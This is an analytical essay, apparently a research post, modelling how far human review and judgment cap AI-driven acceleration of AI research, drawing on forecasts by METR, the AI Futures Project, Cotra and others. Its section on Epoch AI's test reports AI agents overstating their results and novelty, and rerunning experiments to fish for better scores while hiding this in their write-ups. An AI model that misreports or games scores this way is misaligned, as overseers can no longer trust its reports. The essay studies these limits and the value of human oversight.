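At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes J^h × A^(1 − h), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and the limit disappears. The table gives the limits for a human share of 25 percent. Its last column is for a laboratory where the people who used to do the other work can switch to judging.

| Elasticity | Limit if the amount of judgment stays fixed | Limit if everyone moves to judgment |
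|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 1 | none | none |

If everyone moves to judgment, the limit is four times as high because J quadruples. Amdahl's law describes the case where the elasticity e is 0 and everyone moves, so the work and the checking go together in fixed proportions and people spend the time they save on checking more items. With fixed judgment and an e of 0.5, the algebra happens to give the same formula as Amdahl's law. Fixed judgment better describes a laboratory where only the senior researchers can tell good results from bad ones and already spend all their time doing so.

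Early measurements provide little information about these limits. If judgment stays fixed and the other work grows fourfold, output rises to 2.3 times its starting level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and to 2.7 times with an elasticity of 0.8. Nobody can measure research output precisely enough to tell those results apart, yet the most that output can grow, however much the other work increases, is to 4 times its starting level in the first case and 256 times in the second.

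### What the published models assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, cuts these to eight. Both models divide research tasks into those AI has automated and those it has not, then combine labor with compute.

| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
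|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.33 (coding tasks) | 0 |
| Elasticity between labor and compute | 0.87 | 1 |
| Whether AI ever automates every task | Yes, for coding | No, it only gets closer |
| Whether research judgment is a separate skill | Yes | No |

The evidence for these values is thin. Kwa calls his own "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He reports that Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, wanted an elasticity below 1 between labor and compute because a value of 1 would let unlimited compute produce unlimited progress with the same researchers. Kwa finds that less implausible than Lifland does, and argues that the choice matters little as long as the ratio of labor to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If labor and compute count equally and compute is fixed, ten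 times the labor multiplies research output by 3.2 at an elasticity of 1 and by 2.9 at 0.87. A hundred times the labor multiplies it by 10 at an elasticity of 1 and by 6.8 at 0.87.

Kwa's separate note on Anthropic gives some evidence on the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code as before, and he assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and have divided their time sensibly since. If neither kind of work could replace the other, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers would have only twice as much time for everything else. An eightfold rise therefore requires some substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast as before and take up only 17 percent of working time. A lower elasticity would require an even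 more extreme change, which Kwa doubts happened, so he expects the elasticity to be at least 0.5.

Kwa's result depends on a new line of code being worth as much as an old one. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. One of his colleagues suggested that, without padding and low-value code, the real increase at Anthropic might be closer to 2.5 times. With that figure and the same 23-fold coding speed, the elasticity is about 0.1. Instant coding could then make these researchers at most 2.2 times as productive, compared with 4 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

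The share of the work that humans must do is also poorly known. Epoch AI has made a first list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are staff judgments, and a forecaster would also need to know how many hours each task takes.

### Review in METR's simpler model

In METR's simpler model, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L researchers achieve as much as L/(1 − f) would without AI. Review is one of the remaining tasks until AI can do it. Research output is

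(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where C is compute, and α and ζ set how much labor and compute matter. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. He assumed that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which makes labor go 1.3 to 2 times as far. As models improve, f climbs along an S-shaped curve, and in the median simulation it passes 99 percent in 2032.

That curve also leaves out review as a separate limit. On this curve, once AI does more than half the work, each equal step in capability automates about the same fraction of the remaining work, so review hours must shrink as readily as coding hours. At the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied, review hours per finished issue rose by 26 percent after agents arrived. Those firms write ordinary software and their engineers were new to the tools, but the increase is a reason to doubt that review follows the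 same curve as coding.

Suppose that checking results always takes at least 5 percent of the original research hours. Then f can't pass 95 percent, the forecast 99 percent automation never happens, and AI multiplies labor by at most 20. In this model, that limit slows progress surprisingly little. Because α is low, twenty times the labor raises research output only 1.9 times, about as much as one year of compute growth at the model's initial rate of 2.6 times a year. A hundred times the labor would raise it 2.6 times.

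### Review in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model first forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. After that, progress depends on "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. Kwa's description of the model includes no separate parameter for human review. Before the Automated Coder, checking code is one of the tasks AI has not yet taken over. The automation curve levels off at 105 percent by default, so AI eventually takes over all of them. Deciding which research results deserve follow-up seems to be part of taste, and AI can surpass the best people's taste in the model.

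The model's 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is very wide, from 2 to 201 times. At the low end, the remaining work limits the pace nearly as much as review does in a job that is half review, while at the high end human judgment hardly limits it.

The AI Futures Project's forecast date for the Automated Coder used to depend on METR's time horizons. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the project began anchoring its model to coding uplift and revenue instead, and its forecasts came out slightly earlier.

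Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts much further in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They infer that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

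A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI for which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. This definition compares an all-AI team with an all-human team, so a company could reach that point and still get much better results from AIs whose work people check. If the AIs alone were worth ten human teams, and AIs with human reviewers were worth fifteen, review would still be valuable and might still limit the pace. The forecast also infers the level of automation from today's pace, and a limit that takes effect only at a higher speed would not show up in today's data.

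### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and more productive researchers speed up only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and compute doesn't change, research output grows with the square root of labor. Cotra therefore squares the speedup needed in algorithms, using a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in the acceleration, and finds that labor would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.

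The same reasoning, run forward, shows what a limit on labor does to progress. Let U be the speedup of research labor and a the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. Then

pace of progress = (1 − a) + a × √U

Cotra's figures imply that a is between a half and two thirds. In the table, U is the highest that Amdahl's formula allows.

| Share of research hours that still needs a person | Limit on labor speedup | Limit on algorithmic progress | Limit on overall pace |
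|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1–2.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 | 2.7–3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 5.5–7 |

Cutting the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit on labor tenfold but the limit on overall pace less than threefold.

The measured pace of progress also gives an upper bound on the share of the original hours spent on judgment that AI could not speed up. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, labor must be 4.2 to 5.8 times as productive, so that share was at most 17 to 24 percent. This is the best available evidence that the limit at a leading laboratory is well above 2, but it depends on a contested estimate.

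Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, labor is only 2.1 to 2.6 times as productive, and the human share could be as high as 47 percent. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether METR considered human review.

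The acceleration may also have a different cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that is still updated, compares each company's record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, much of the doubling did not come from AI doing research, and the upper bound on the human share is too low.

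In METR's simpler model, where the labor exponent is 0.21 instead of one half, AI would have to make labor 30 to 60 times as productive to explain a pace of 1.7. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Either labor matters more than Kwa assumed in February, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### What happens after labor reaches its limit

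New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a fixed speedup in labor speeds up progress only temporarily. In METR's simpler model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (S) is research output divided by S^β. Suppose AI multiplies research output by a constant k. Progress jumps to k times its old rate, but S also rises faster, so each further gain takes more research. The rate drifts back toward what it would have been without AI, and the algorithms end up k^(1/β) times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

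The table converts the head start into months, using the midpoint of Kwa's range for β (0.65) and his starting rate of fivefold growth in efficiency per year.

| Limit on labor speedup | Head start with Kwa's labor exponent | Head start if labor and compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 8 months |
| 20 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 100 | 11 months | 26 months |

These are the largest leads that each limit allows, and they take time to build up. For progress to run away, the limit itself has to keep rising, so the human share has to keep falling as the models improve. Cotra estimates that this is already necessary just to hold the current pace, because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas. She thinks labor may now have to be about 10 times as productive to sustain that pace, though she calls the number very uncertain.

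### Measuring how much faster people work

Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 are far above anything METR has measured directly. Kwa recalls that AI slowed developers down by about 20 percent in the early-2025 experiment, in which they overestimated their time savings. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools but concluded in February 2026 that the new results were unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI, so the sample probably lost the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it has no reliable estimate of the increase.

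METR's survey of technical workers gives a rough trend. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been, gave the lowest answers of any group.

A labor speedup of 2 gives an overall speedup of 1.2 to 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted a similar 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher. The difference could be real, because Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public has and the survey is from early in the year. But nobody has run an experiment on Anthropic's staff, and people who like their tools have overestimated the benefit before.

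### Research that people had to check

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents can do a whole research project. The agents had to invent a method for the later stage of a model's training that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers that the agents had never seen. Each agent got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.

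GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. That fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI corrected for the method's slower training and excluded gains from rerunning. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 seemed to remember the original paper but did not match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the known method and gave up after several bad results, so in this test the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them.

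Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, overstated their results and the novelty of their work in their write-ups. Both also reran nearly identical experiments, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of using it.

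A laboratory could automate part of that check. Suppose a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. A program can require agents to fix the number of runs in advance, repeat the winning version several more times, and report the average of the repeats. This uses compute but almost no human time. Detecting that a method described as new came from earlier work would be harder to automate. In this case the researchers had to read the models' reasoning to see it.

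Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents finished all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents the study to a wider audience, argues that most evidence of AI doing research comes from narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify.

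Two rejections are a small sample. Even an agent that succeeds 77 percent of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the study shows how demanding such checking can be, since the reviewers had already done the research. Few laboratories could find reviewers like that for every project their agents finish.

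### A result that one number can check

Some parts of AI research need hardly any review. Before a company trains a model to be a useful assistant, it trains the model to predict text. The "pretraining loss" measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A program can calculate this without anyone reading the model's output. If an agent proposes a change that lowers the loss on text the agent could not access, a researcher can confirm the gain from one number.

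In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using the company's own code as the test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should have slowed instead.

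If AI research caused the change, human judgment was not limiting this kind of work in 2026. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog of human work, followed by larger training runs on compute OpenAI already had, would bend the curve in the same way at the same time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be ruled out first. The data so far fit both explanations. A backlog can produce only one such jump, so if the loss keeps falling at the new rate for another year or two, AI becomes a more likely cause.

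### Whether AI research is easy to verify

A common reply to the review argument is that AI research suits automation unusually well because experiments produce scores. If checking a result takes no human time, α in the earlier formula for review hours is close to zero, and longer projects need no extra review time. The loss data support this for pretraining. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts that AI will reach time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. But the same article puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent. The gap between the forecasts suggests that some AI research is hard to verify or needs more new ideas.

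Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from the verifiable part of the work. Lorica notes that many of the measurements behind METR's estimate for Anthropic involve tasks with clear answers, and the time horizons in Kinniment and colleagues' update have the same weakness. Progress on such tasks could double in speed while progress on other tasks sped up much less.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant, and that developers could easily game it. Epoch AI's test concerned reinforcement learning, and the agents in it did game their scores. A company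 that let agents optimize a metric would need people to check now and then whether the metric still measured what the company wanted.

Somebody also has to choose the number and the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol found a training configuration, selected processors and ran the training from a short prompt. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim by explaining what Sol had not come up with itself. That was still a lot of work to delegate, but people had already decided to build the smaller model and what it should be good at. In Liang's model, a person has to make decisions like these because they are novel and an AI cannot predict them.

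The counter-reply is that verifying results and choosing directions take separate human hours. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to spend 15 percent of their time checking results, 10 percent choosing directions and the rest on work that AI now does instantly. The limit on labor is then 4. If tests take over all the checking, the limit on labor rises to 10, and by the earlier table the limit on the overall pace rises from at most 1.7 to at most 2.4. Neither limit rises further until AI also gets better at choosing directions.

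When results are easy to verify, agents could in principle test every idea instead of choosing among them, but this takes more compute. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas succeeds and one in fifty of an agent's, and each test takes 3,000 processor-hours, the budget in Epoch AI's experiment. Each success then takes 15,000 processor-hours if the researcher chooses the ideas and 150,000 if the agent does. If labor and compute matter equally, using ten times as much compute per success cancels out a tenfold gain in labor, since √10 × √0.1 is 1. Testing everything works best when small experiments predict the results of large ones. When they don't, good judgment about what to test saves compute, the resource laboratories have least of.

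People may also keep reviewing by choice after they no longer have to. Kaplan argues that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight because they remain uncertain whether their models share human aims. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no such deliberate slowdown. If oversight kept people working 5 percent of the original research hours, progress could still be about three times as fast at first as it would be without AI. By the head-start calculation, though, it would end up 7 to 17 months ahead and then return to the pace that compute and hiring allow.
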